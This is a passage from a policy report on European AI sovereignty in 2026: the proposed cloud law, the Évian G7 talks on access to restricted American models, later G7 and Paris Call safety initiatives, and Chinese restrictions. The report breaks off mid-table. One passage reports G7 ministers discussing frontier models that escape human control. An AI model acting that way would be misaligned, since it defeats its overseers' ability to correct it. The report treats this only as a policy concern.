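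The 12-month deadline for moving looks optimistic. France's health data platform stayed with Microsoft for years after critics first objected. A hospital network with thousands of connected programs could not safely replace its cloud in a year, and a botched move might harm patients more than the risk of a cut-off. A longer deadline for complicated systems, with a tested emergency plan in the meantime, would be safer.

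The scheme could also burden the companies it is supposed to help. Small providers could certify themselves at level 1 without waiting for approval, but would have to pay for an audit at the higher levels. Read literally, the rules on auditors' independence would also bar a firm from auditing the same provider twice within ten years. Amazon could afford to find a new auditor each time more easily than a small Slovenian hosting company could.

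### Protectionism and American retaliation

Several European organisations support CADA, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory, according to *Cloud and AI development act* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. A Euronews article (2026) calls it "intrusive market engineering" but argues that the EU could not triple its data-centre capacity without it. Jones Day calls the implications for American cloud companies "immediate and material".

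Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* instead describes the scheme as a risk-based approach that does not exclude non-EU providers. Both descriptions are partly right. American companies could compete much as they do now at level 1, which the Commission expects to be enough for many public bodies, but they would be shut out in practice at levels 3 and 4. How much the scheme restricts them therefore depends on how many activities governments assign to the higher levels, and no government has assigned any yet.

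The legal defence relies on the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which lets members restrict access when necessary to protect public order. The Commission can make a good case for police records or military logistics, especially after June. But a challenger could point out that one of CADA's stated objectives is to increase European companies' share of the market, which has little to do with public order, and that two of the six conditions for approving a foreign country concern access for European sellers. A country could protect data perfectly and still fail because it bought too little from Europe. Removing those two conditions would reduce the EU's bargaining power somewhat but make the security argument more convincing.

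In December 2025 the US Trade Representative warned that it might retaliate against European digital rules by imposing fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP and Mistral among the possible targets. The warning concerned existing laws and fines, not CADA, but it shows that US retaliation could first hurt the companies the package is meant to strengthen.

European officials can point out that the American export programme also favours domestic suppliers, through its 51 per cent tests for hardware and ownership. That weakens the American complaint about fairness but doesn't make retaliation less likely. Europe has more to lose from a dispute, because the United States supplies its chips, cloud services and best AI models.

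### European data centres full of American chips

A sceptic could argue that these measures would only shift Europe's dependence. If Europe triples its data-centre capacity, it will fill most of the new buildings with Nvidia chips, sending more money to American suppliers and leaving itself with more to lose if they stop selling. CADA leaves room for this, since buyers should in effect favour hardware designed or made in the EU "where feasible" and otherwise accept foreign hardware that improves the security of supply.

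The objection is correct about adding computing capacity but much weaker about keeping existing services running, because installed chips keep working after an export ban. A ministry whose assistant ran on Nvidia chips in a French-owned data centre could have kept using it through an order like the one in June, provided the model was also hosted there. CADA would reduce the risk of sudden interruption for the public bodies it covers, but would leave Europe almost as exposed as before to a long embargo on new chips.

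### Disagreements between governments

In December 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services that would address the reach of foreign laws. So the governments agree that the EU should have a standard, but they have found it much harder to agree on how strict it should be.

EU countries have already argued about this for years in talks on a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services. France wanted the highest grade to require protection from foreign law, while the Netherlands and several other countries feared that this would shut out American suppliers and raise costs. The EU had still not adopted the certificate by June 2026. Under the Commission's CADA proposal, the certificate would cover technical security, and the assurance levels would cover ownership and foreign control. This may allow work on the certificate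 to resume, but the dispute over foreign control would continue under CADA.

CADA would avoid part of the quarrel by leaving the risk assessments to national governments. France could put hospital records at level 3 while the Netherlands chose level 2. But if the Commission thought a government's choice was too low, it could impose a higher level after consulting a committee of national representatives. Governments that see security as a national matter may resist that power. The Commission would also review the criteria for each level at least every 18 months and could change them unless Parliament or the Council objected. Companies might therefore spend heavily to qualify and then find that the requirements had changed.

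### Progress by December 2026

CADA can become law only if Parliament and the Council agree on the same text. Parliament first debated the package on 16 June, the second day of the Évian summit, and Virkkunen argued in the debate that Europe had to secure its digital independence, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*. The European Committee of the Regions, which has only an advisory role, has been consulting interested groups for its own opinion, according to its *Stakeholder consultation on Cloud and AI Development Act* page.

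On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. A week later, EPRS still listed CADA as legislation in progress. In early December, six months after the Commission published its proposal, no agreed text had replaced it, and public buyers had no new obligations.

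The Commission plans a start-up period from 2028 to 2030, so Parliament and the Council have about a year to agree on the law if it is to begin on time. Changes to the definition of a cloud service and the criteria for level 3 would matter most. Including AI models in the definition would make CADA address the problem that appeared in June much more directly, but ministries would find it harder to find a supplier that qualified.

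## What was negotiated at Évian and what followed

On 15 June, the evening before the European Parliament first debated the Tech Sovereignty package, officials from several countries used the summit's opening dinner to discuss how to get more access to American AI. They talked mainly with Howard Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published by Arab News. He was the obvious person to approach because he had signed the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

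### What each side brought

The allies had no right to the models, so they had to persuade Washington that sharing them served American interests. Their best argument was that companies on both sides of the Atlantic often run the same programs, so letting European banks and power companies check theirs with Mythos would leave attackers from China or elsewhere fewer ways in. The National, an Emirati newspaper, quotes diplomatic sources as saying that if Washington did not want China to catch up, it should let trusted partners "exchange innovations".

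American officials answered, reasonably, that giving more organisations access to a model creates more opportunities to misuse it. They already thought some Mythos users were too close to China.

The commercial argument was weaker. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026), Macron warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access. But customers can leave only if they have an alternative, and in June only American companies sold the best models.

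The day before the leaders' lunch with AI executives, Kirton wrote that the executives could make the allies' case to Trump. They could tell him that they needed "critical inputs" from other G7 countries to protect American networks and stay ahead of China. They could also ask for coordinated rules, so that they would not have to follow eight different sets. Some of these inputs, such as ASML's chipmaking machines, are certainly critical. But no ally seems to have publicly threatened to withhold anything, and stopping ASML's sales would have reduced the supply of chips that Europe itself buys.

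A White House official told Reuters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 two weeks after the summit, through Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department. The allies' appeals may have added to the pressure on Lutnick, but none of the published terms came from them.

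### The lunch on 17 June

Diplomats still described the talks on sharing advanced models as "delicate and evolving" when the leaders met the executives on the last day, according to The National. Trump sat between Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose newest models were offline, attracted the most attention and also met separately with Macron. Alexandr Wang of Meta and the heads of the smaller laboratories from the other G7 countries also attended. Vivek Raghavan, the founder of Sarvam AI, was due to represent India.

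The Europeans apparently planned to stay out of Trump's quarrel with Anthropic, which he had called "woke", and to lobby for Europe to count as a trusted partner. Von der Leyen's speech at the lunch followed that plan. She said sharing technology was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because Europeans and Americans already relied on each other's technology and their financial systems were connected. She said the United States had the best models and the EU was becoming a leading market for industrial AI. She also praised American efforts to make companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

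Macron was blunter when he spoke after the lunch. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist". He accepted that a government might need to restrict a dangerous model, but objected that Washington had limited access to its own citizens when it could have extended it to other democracies. When a reporter asked whether the G7 had requested access to Anthropic's models, he said he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself.

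Carney called for "unhindered access to AI". Taken literally, that is more than von der Leyen asked for, and it is hard to reconcile with any scheme that lets Washington approve foreign users and later remove them.

On access, the American executives were closer to the Europeans than to their own government, which is unsurprising because their companies earn money from foreign customers. Chatham House notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared to support G7 cooperation and equitable access. In his speech, Altman called for an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing models and analyse their risks impartially. He said companies should not shape the technology alone. A forum with published standards would also suit OpenAI commercially, because it would be more predictable than an export order. Nine days after the speech, OpenAI had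 to limit the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

Not all the smaller companies blamed Washington. Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn in Italy, told Politico that American officials had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' ability to find software flaws. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said he had urged the democracies to make sure they produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. He meant that they should overtake China. Cohere, which is Canadian, would be an obvious candidate for public support.

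Gomez also told the Associated Press that participants at the lunch had discussed "a number of proposals" for governing AI together. He said, "I think the consensus was we need something".

### Asking for more American AI while trying to need it less

The leaders who asked for American models at Évian also wanted to depend on them less. Von der Leyen had presented the Tech Sovereignty package two weeks earlier. Merz said in the same remarks that new technologies should be available to all countries and that Europe needed to catch up. Macron promised more money for French AI companies so that France would not be left behind if international cooperation broke down. Bitter concludes that the G7's members intend to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation, but leaves open whether they can do so for long.

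In the short run the two aims mostly support each other. European models and data centres will take years to build, and a company without the best tools in the meantime would lose business to American competitors and have less to spend on European suppliers. A government with a tolerable alternative can also bargain harder, because it can turn down bad terms.

The aims conflict when customers choose what to buy. If a French bank has reliable access to Mythos, it has less reason to pay Mistral for security tools, and Mistral needs customers like that bank to fund its next model. Governments could offset the lost sales by buying European products, as the Commission proposes.

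How customers use a model also affects how dependent they become on it. If a power company uses Mythos to find flaws in its control software, fixes them, and then loses the model because Washington withdraws it, the repairs remain, although the company will need another way to check its next update. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around the same model would have to rebuild that system. The access that diplomats discussed at Évian was chiefly for cyber defence, so it would have added less to Europe's dependence than general access.

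The terms of access could create another conflict. Under CADA, the Commission could approve a foreign country's cloud companies for sensitive public work only if that country cannot force them to interrupt a service. A scheme in which Washington decides which foreigners may use a model relies on that same power. A European government could legally both join the scheme and apply CADA, because the purchasing rules would not bind private companies. But Washington might ask for softer cloud rules in return for access, and the Commission would then have to choose between access and its stricter rules.

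### The trusted partners scheme

The Financial Times first reported the plan to give selected foreigners access to advanced American models. Reuters confirmed it on 16 June with three diplomatic sources, who spoke during the talks. Neither the White House nor the French presidency published a text, so the details come from officials who had an interest in making the idea sound promising.

One of the sources said the partners could be countries or companies. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that there would be only "a limited number" of them. They would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. The sources talked about access, which probably meant using the models as a hosted service, since developers would be reluctant to hand over copies of models this good at hacking.

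Whether countries or companies qualified would have affected who could use the models and how easily Washington could withdraw access. If Germany qualified as a country, any German hospital or software firm could presumably use the models, and Washington could stop them only by openly excluding an ally. If companies qualified one by one, a large German bank might get access while a small supplier of hospital software waited. Washington could also drop a single company without much publicity.

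The sources did not say who would pick the partners. The allies could have proposed names or negotiated criteria, but as the law stood that week, the final decision would have been Lutnick's, because foreigners needed a licence from his department to use either model.

For some organisations, the scheme would only have restored access they had just lost. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals, telecoms companies and power and water suppliers. Under the scheme, the US government would have chosen who got access, a decision that had largely been Anthropic's. European officials also made a separate request for EU access to Mythos to study its security implications.

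The label "trusted partners" caused confusion because it was used in three ways. In Trump's order of 2 June, it meant the organisations that get a model early, after the government has seen it. At Évian, it meant foreigners who would be allowed past the export controls. On 26 June, nine days after the summit, Lutnick used it for the American institutions he cleared to use Mythos 5.

When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, the allies lost their most urgent reason to negotiate. Bitter wrote in mid-July that Macron expected progress on broader access within weeks. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an agreement, membership list or application procedure, so the scheme does not appear to exist as a joint arrangement. Some foreign organisations may still have privileged access through Anthropic's own programme for defenders, which does not depend on a G7 agreement.

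### What the leaders put in writing

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, as Macron (2026) said in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. They cover geopolitical crises, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of minors online, but none is devoted to AI.

Frontier AI appears in one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" from AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They ask the G7's cyber expert group, whose members come from financial authorities, to share more information and identify good practice "as appropriate". They also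 encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to other G7 groups. iTnews reasonably described this as a vow of closer ties on AI, though most of the paragraph is a request for further discussion.

Two other passages in the growth statement use language that could apply to the American order, but they appear in other contexts. In a paragraph on energy prices and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the leaders call on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". In a passage on "non-market policies and practices", the G7's usual term for the subsidies and overproduction it associates with China, they promise to look for weaknesses in critical technologies and to reduce "excessive dependencies". The seven leaders, including Trump, could therefore agree that export restrictions and technological dependence are problems, as long as the text did not apply either idea to American AI.

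Bitter argues that Évian was strong on substance, partly because the leaders unanimously agreed to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. The quoted words come from the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), and Bitter leaves out the end of the sentence, where the leaders give the purpose as "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Without that ending, the passage sounds like a commitment to test frontier models together. The full sentence says only that research and policymaking benefit from these things, although the leaders add that they will support such research. It does not address who may use Mythos or who should test it for hacking ability. Bitter's other example, the work for the cyber expert group, does concern frontier models but is much vaguer.

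The call on minors also contains the leaders' most specific language on AI products. They want chatbot providers to add protective default settings, parental controls and age checks. These measures are voluntary unless national law requires them.

Macron told the closing press conference that the leaders had agreed on more than the texts show. He said a number of democracies would build a "platform" over the coming months for setting common AI standards and cooperating on cybersecurity, and that ministers would finalise the work in September. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* describes a looser result, in which the leaders explored common principles on access but did not agree on a joint declaration. Both accounts may be accurate, because leaders can agree to keep working on something before they settle its content, but officials who were not in the room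 had nothing in writing to carry out.

### Compared with the forecast

Scott predicted before the summit that any language on governing AI would probably be watered down. The request to "further discuss" the risks fits that prediction. It is harder to tell whether the language on access and the platform was watered down, because no drafts are public. Negotiators may have removed a stronger passage or never tried to write one.

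The meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris on 29 May provides clearer evidence of dilution. The energy impact of AI was a key sticking point with the United States, according to CP24 (2026). The ministers' final declaration covers it only in terms of energy consumption, although the wider dispute was about the environmental impact of computing. The declaration also reaffirmed an "innovation-friendly approach" to digital policy, language Washington could readily accept.

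Kirton gives a reason to take even modest G7 promises seriously. By his group's count, members have complied with 74 per cent of their past summit commitments on AI and quantum computing. Compliance with the digital commitments made in Canada in 2025 averaged 91 per cent, with the United States at 84 per cent. These are respectable figures, but governments can easily keep a promise to hold discussions, so a high score for Évian would not show that the summit had changed much.

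Chatham House argues that France could have been bolder by publishing extra declarations backed by the other six members and the partner countries, without asking the United States to sign. Macron chose to avoid any risk of alienating Trump. That was probably sensible on access, which only Washington could grant. On testing standards, the others could have gone ahead without the United States, and in November France tried something close to this.

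### The September meeting and the ministers' talks in October

Macron had announced a meeting for September, but no joint text from that month appears to be public. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board", according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would evaluate models before developers released them. Carney had said the week before that a body of this kind, similar to the Financial Stability Board, would make sense. He used to chair that board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators. Solomon's conversation may have been the meeting Macron had announced, or just a call.

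By then the discussion had moved from access towards safety. Warnings about the dangers of AI had caused alarm in several countries in the weeks before Solomon spoke, and governments were asking how to check models before release.

At the start of September, however, innovation ministers from the G20, which includes all the G7 countries, met in North Carolina and called on countries to refrain from rules that would hinder technological innovation, including in AI, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). A board that only published evaluations could be consistent with that statement, but a power to delay releases would be much harder to reconcile with it, and the United States would be unlikely to accept such a board.

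G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the group planned tabletop exercises on AI risks, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that the group has not set a date. The plan is the most direct result of the growth statement so far, and a useful one, because bank regulators who have rehearsed an AI-assisted attack will know whom to call during a real one.

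The digital ministers met online on 20 October to follow up on the Paris meeting and Évian, and the United States took part. The Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) details the resulting statement, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that behave in unintended ways and escape human control. The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks before and after release, and saw a need to coordinate the sharing of information about risks and incidents.

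France issued the text as a chair's statement, in which the host reports on a discussion, so it commits the other governments less than the declaration they had adopted together in May. The statement favours voluntary methods, such as working with developers and using the reports that 31 organisations have submitted under the Hiroshima AI Process.

The most concrete idea in the statement is a new high-level group on frontier AI, which the ministers listed as one option. It would address the current split of the subject among four G7 groups, which report to different officials in digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. If a model started breaking into banks and power companies at once, several of these groups would each be responsible for part of the problem. The ministers did not decide to create the new group, and the trusted partners scheme does not appear in the account of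 their meeting. By the end of October, the option of a new group was the closest the G7 had come to the platform Macron described in June.

Britain and Canada moved faster by working as a pair. On 13 October they renewed their AI security partnership, agreeing to share information about frontier models' risks and abilities and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). Canada gains a partner that has already tested American models, though neither country can license those models to the other.

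### The Paris Call and a European research initiative

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, for what amounted to a second attempt at an agreement on frontier AI. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Évian meeting among the talks it builds on. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public collection.

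That would help governments without large testing institutes. A Norwegian ministry choosing between two models could compare their results without repeating the tests. But the declaration does not give the ministry any right to use either model. In the opening sentence, the signatories say they want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but the commitments that follow are about safety.

Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

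This was close to the format that Chatham House had recommended in June, since it did not require Trump's agreement. Yet Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan were also missing from the 9 November list of signatories, so American resistance cannot fully explain Évian's limited results on AI. These four countries may have disliked the wording, had little time to study it, or preferred to keep such work inside the G7, where the United States takes part. The declaration remains open, and some of them may sign later.

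CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. Companies promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but they have not agreed on common limits, so each can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to release. The wording is also slightly uncertain, because the French version lists "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version, otherwise almost identical in that passage, omits it. The difference matters because a promise to test models is worth more if someone checks that the tests took place.

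On 2 December Macron's government returned to the other half of the argument he had made at Évian. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announces a European partnership of public and private organisations to advance research on sovereign AI, which it calls historic. Europeans can start such a partnership without US cooperation, which a trusted partners scheme would require. But research that begins in December 2026 will not help a company that loses access to its American model in 2027.

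## The argument that independence from both powers is unrealistic

The research partnership that the Élysée announced in December was one of many AI projects meant to make countries more self-reliant. By the middle of 2026, governments outside the United States and China were already backing 184 such projects. In a July article titled *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream*, The Economist had argued that these projects would not make most countries independent.

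The argument has three premises. Most countries will have to build their AI systems on American chips, Chinese open-weight models or both. Washington has shown that it can restrict access to American technology, and Beijing is considering restrictions of its own. Most governments could not afford to do without the two suppliers.

The Economist is less clear about what would count as success. It defines sovereign AI as the idea that countries should limit their dependence on foreign providers by developing domestic firms and infrastructure, and a country could do this partially. The article's title sets a much harder test, independence from both powers. The article concludes that most governments cannot afford "anything remotely resembling AI sovereignty", but evidence that full independence is too expensive does not show that reducing dependence is also too expensive.

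### The companion editorial

The Economist's July editorial *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* (reprinted in India as Hindustan Times' *How to make AI safe*, dated 16 July 2026) calls state-backed attempts to catch up with America's frontier models "doomed". OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and the editorial considers any effort that spends much less "not credible". It also argues that governments are bad at research that needs expensive staff and risky bets. Its example is Quaero, a largely forgotten rival to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005.

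The Economist recommends that most countries build data centres instead. These would let them run AI on sensitive data, protect them from a sudden loss of computing power, and make it credible that they could switch to open-weight models. The main obstacles are permits and electricity. Connecting a new data centre to the grid takes an average of three and a half years in Germany and three in Britain, compared with two in the United States. The Economist cites a Carnegie Endowment estimate that a nine-month delay damages a data centre's finances almost as much as doubling its electricity bill for life. It considers subsidies unnecessary because AI companies are desperate for compute and will pay for it.

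The rest of the editorial's advice is about bargaining. A country could offer data centres to an American developer in return for a promise of the same models Americans get. It could also become a large customer, giving the developer a reason to lobby Washington on its behalf. The editorial says the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea should protect the parts of the chip supply chain they dominate. It prefers the United States to China as a partner because America is a democracy, but advises countries to collect every source of leverage they can.

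### What governments are paying for

The Economist took its figures on state-backed projects from CNAS, the Washington think tank whose index leaves out the United States and China. According to CNAS, the number of projects grew fivefold over 2024 and 2025, and governments had announced more than $70 billion of investment in them. The index was still in its first version at the time, covering 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors on the blog consensusdrift. The total of 184 comes from an August update.

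CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* limits the index to projects with government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and "material public investment" in domestic compute, models or data. A shared computing centre at the University of Cape Town, with an infrastructure grant of about $4.2 million, counts as one project, and so does Abu Dhabi's government cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion. The number of projects is therefore a good measure of how many governments are interested, but not of what they can do.

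The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. If those shares also apply to the $70 billion, Europe, the Americas, Africa and the rest of Asia have less than $14 billion between them. Few countries outside the ten largest spenders have disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars.

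Even these sums may overstate the effort. CNAS warns that its totals mix money spent with signed contracts, approved budgets and plans that governments have only announced. But some governments do not disclose what they pay. South Korea, for example, has published no figure for its contribution to a large language model that SK Telecom released in December 2025.

### American chips, but not necessarily Chinese models

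The premise about chips is correct for now. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and its American rivals supply many of the others. Abu Dhabi's cloud uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a system that the American company Oracle operates. A French supercomputer upgrade in Montpellier uses 112 AMD processors. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China soon doing without American technology.

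The share of projects in the index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. This trend seems to count against this argument, but a project with only domestic partners can still run on foreign hardware. SK Telecom trained its model on Nvidia chips, although every partner listed for the model is South Korean.

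The premise about Chinese models is weaker. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which open-weight model they started from, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. France's Mistral and Google's Gemma tied for second. Chinese models appear in six countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

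Those choices partly reflect what was available when the projects began. Chinese models were almost absent from the index before 2025, but the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so new projects may well choose them more often. A government that wants the best model it can download will probably choose a Chinese one. If it needs only a decent model to adapt to its own language, it can choose an American or French one, or train its own. As of June 2026, the index included 21 models that countries had trained or were training from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

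The economist Tera Allas thinks much of the sovereignty debate underrates such alternatives. In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), she cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade concentrated in a few sellers. She asks which uses of AI justify paying for sovereignty, rather than whether a country has it. Her argument works well for models, where a buyer that accepts lower quality can choose between several countries. Advanced AI chips look more like the remaining quarter, because no country outside the United States and China sells a comparable product in volume.

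### Restrictions on American and Chinese models

The June order against Anthropic shows that Washington can cut off foreigners' access to a model. Pablo Chavez of CNAS told The Economist that the order belonged to a "long line of events" in which the United States had used its technological position as a weapon. Access returned unevenly, and on 8 July, a week after the controls ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

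The editorial goes further and predicts that both governments will restrict models for economic and strategic reasons as well as for safety. That may happen, but the June order is weak evidence for it because the order also affected American customers.

Reuters reported on 7 July, in an article republished by The Straits Times, that China's commerce ministry had held meetings over the previous month with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models. Two of the sources said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as crimes under the national security law and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

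Beijing had not made a decision. The sources said any limits might cover only future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. A group of Chinese legal experts who met in May proposed one possible design. Developers would register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive frontier models private or inside China. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) interprets the talks as an attempt to gain the same control over releases that Washington was acquiring.

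China has presented its models to poorer countries as a cheap and open tool for development, and Semafor notes that restricting foreign access could undermine that pitch. A Chinese academic quoted in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) urged Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers while Trump was giving it the opportunity. Later in July, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. No Chinese limit on foreign access appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

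American policy may affect the supply of Chinese models sooner than Chinese policy does. According to Greenberg Traurig, US exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in other companies' data centres abroad. The American regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that practice.

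Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the model is behind schedule, and the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

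Z.ai's delay began before the rule, and the rule may not be its only cause. Chinese developers have kept their costs down partly through distillation, or training on American models' answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) said on 17 November that this practice could undercut the American chip controls. But OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking it, and one source blamed their safeguards for part of Z.ai's delay.

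The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combination as very serious for the Chinese companies. The known effect so far is slower releases, which is milder than the title suggests. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model's 750 billion parameters perform like two or three trillion.

Washington could also act against the use of Chinese models. In July the administration was considering a ban on the leading ones, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that he did not support a ban, although his company competes with the Chinese models. The administration does not appear to have imposed one. An American ban would not directly bind a German company, but the company could lose access to a Chinese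 model it rents through an American cloud provider.

This makes the premise about access somewhat stronger than The Economist's version. A European company might plan to switch to Chinese models if Washington cut off the American ones, but American decisions also influence how good Chinese models are and how often new ones appear. Having both suppliers is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems. A company could still keep any open-weight model it had already downloaded, so the damage would depend on how quickly newer models improved.

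### What it costs to catch up

Governments are spending far less than the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than the combined $70 billion that the governments in CNAS's tally had announced. Canada's national AI strategy is worth C$2.3 billion, or US$1.6 billion, according to Wang.

Private investment can be much larger. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch* that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, plans to put up to €75 billion into French data centres. That is part of a €93 billion total from Choose France, the government's campaign to attract foreign investors. This money would add computing capacity in France, but investors will expect to rent that capacity to whoever pays most, which will often be an American developer.

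Comparing public budgets with the sums that AI companies have raised can mislead, because the companies spend money on much more than training models. They also serve hundreds of millions of users, run experiments that fail, and reserve chips years ahead. A government that wanted one capable model for its own ministries would not need to pay for all of that.

SK Telecom's model indicates the lower end of the range. The company trained the 519-billion-parameter model from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips, which is at most 2.7 million chip-hours. Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour to rent at the end of October 2026, according to a price index cited by The Business Times. Even at that price, the training run would have cost at most about $21 million, which most European governments could afford.

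A frontier model costs more, but perhaps less than people assume. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

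If a modern Nvidia chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost a little over $200 million at the October rental price. The 3,800 chips on which Mistral trained Large 4 could do the work in about ten months. One of the EU's planned gigafactories, with 100,000 chips, could do it in about 12 days.

So Europe has, or will soon have, enough chips for a training run of that size, but it lacks the knowledge to use them. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven the recent growth in capabilities more than additional compute has. Many of those algorithms are trade secrets, so a rival has to rediscover them through experiments. Those experiments also need compute, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The $200 million would pay for the final run but not for the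 years of experiments needed to learn how to set it up.

Moonshot is the best counterexample to the editorial's claim that nobody can compete without spending about $100 billion. Its Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models in July, according to Fortune, and Chinese developers generally work at much lower cost. But they saved money partly by distilling American models. A European developer that copied this method would need continued access to the models it was trying to replace, and American companies would probably try to block the distillation.

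The claim therefore overstates the difficulty of matching one existing model, but it is much more convincing about staying at the frontier year after year.

### Following a year behind

A cheaper plan would be to let the Americans pay for each advance and copy it later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a year-old model with about a sixth of the compute the original needed.

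Catching up is difficult because the leading models keep improving in the meantime. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks.

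The table combines the two rates as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that both rates stay constant and that the leader now handles 27-hour tasks. The second column shows the compute a follower needs to match a model of that age, as a share of the compute the leader used to train it.

| How far behind | Compute needed to match the older model | Length of task handled |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | About 41% | About 8.5 hours |
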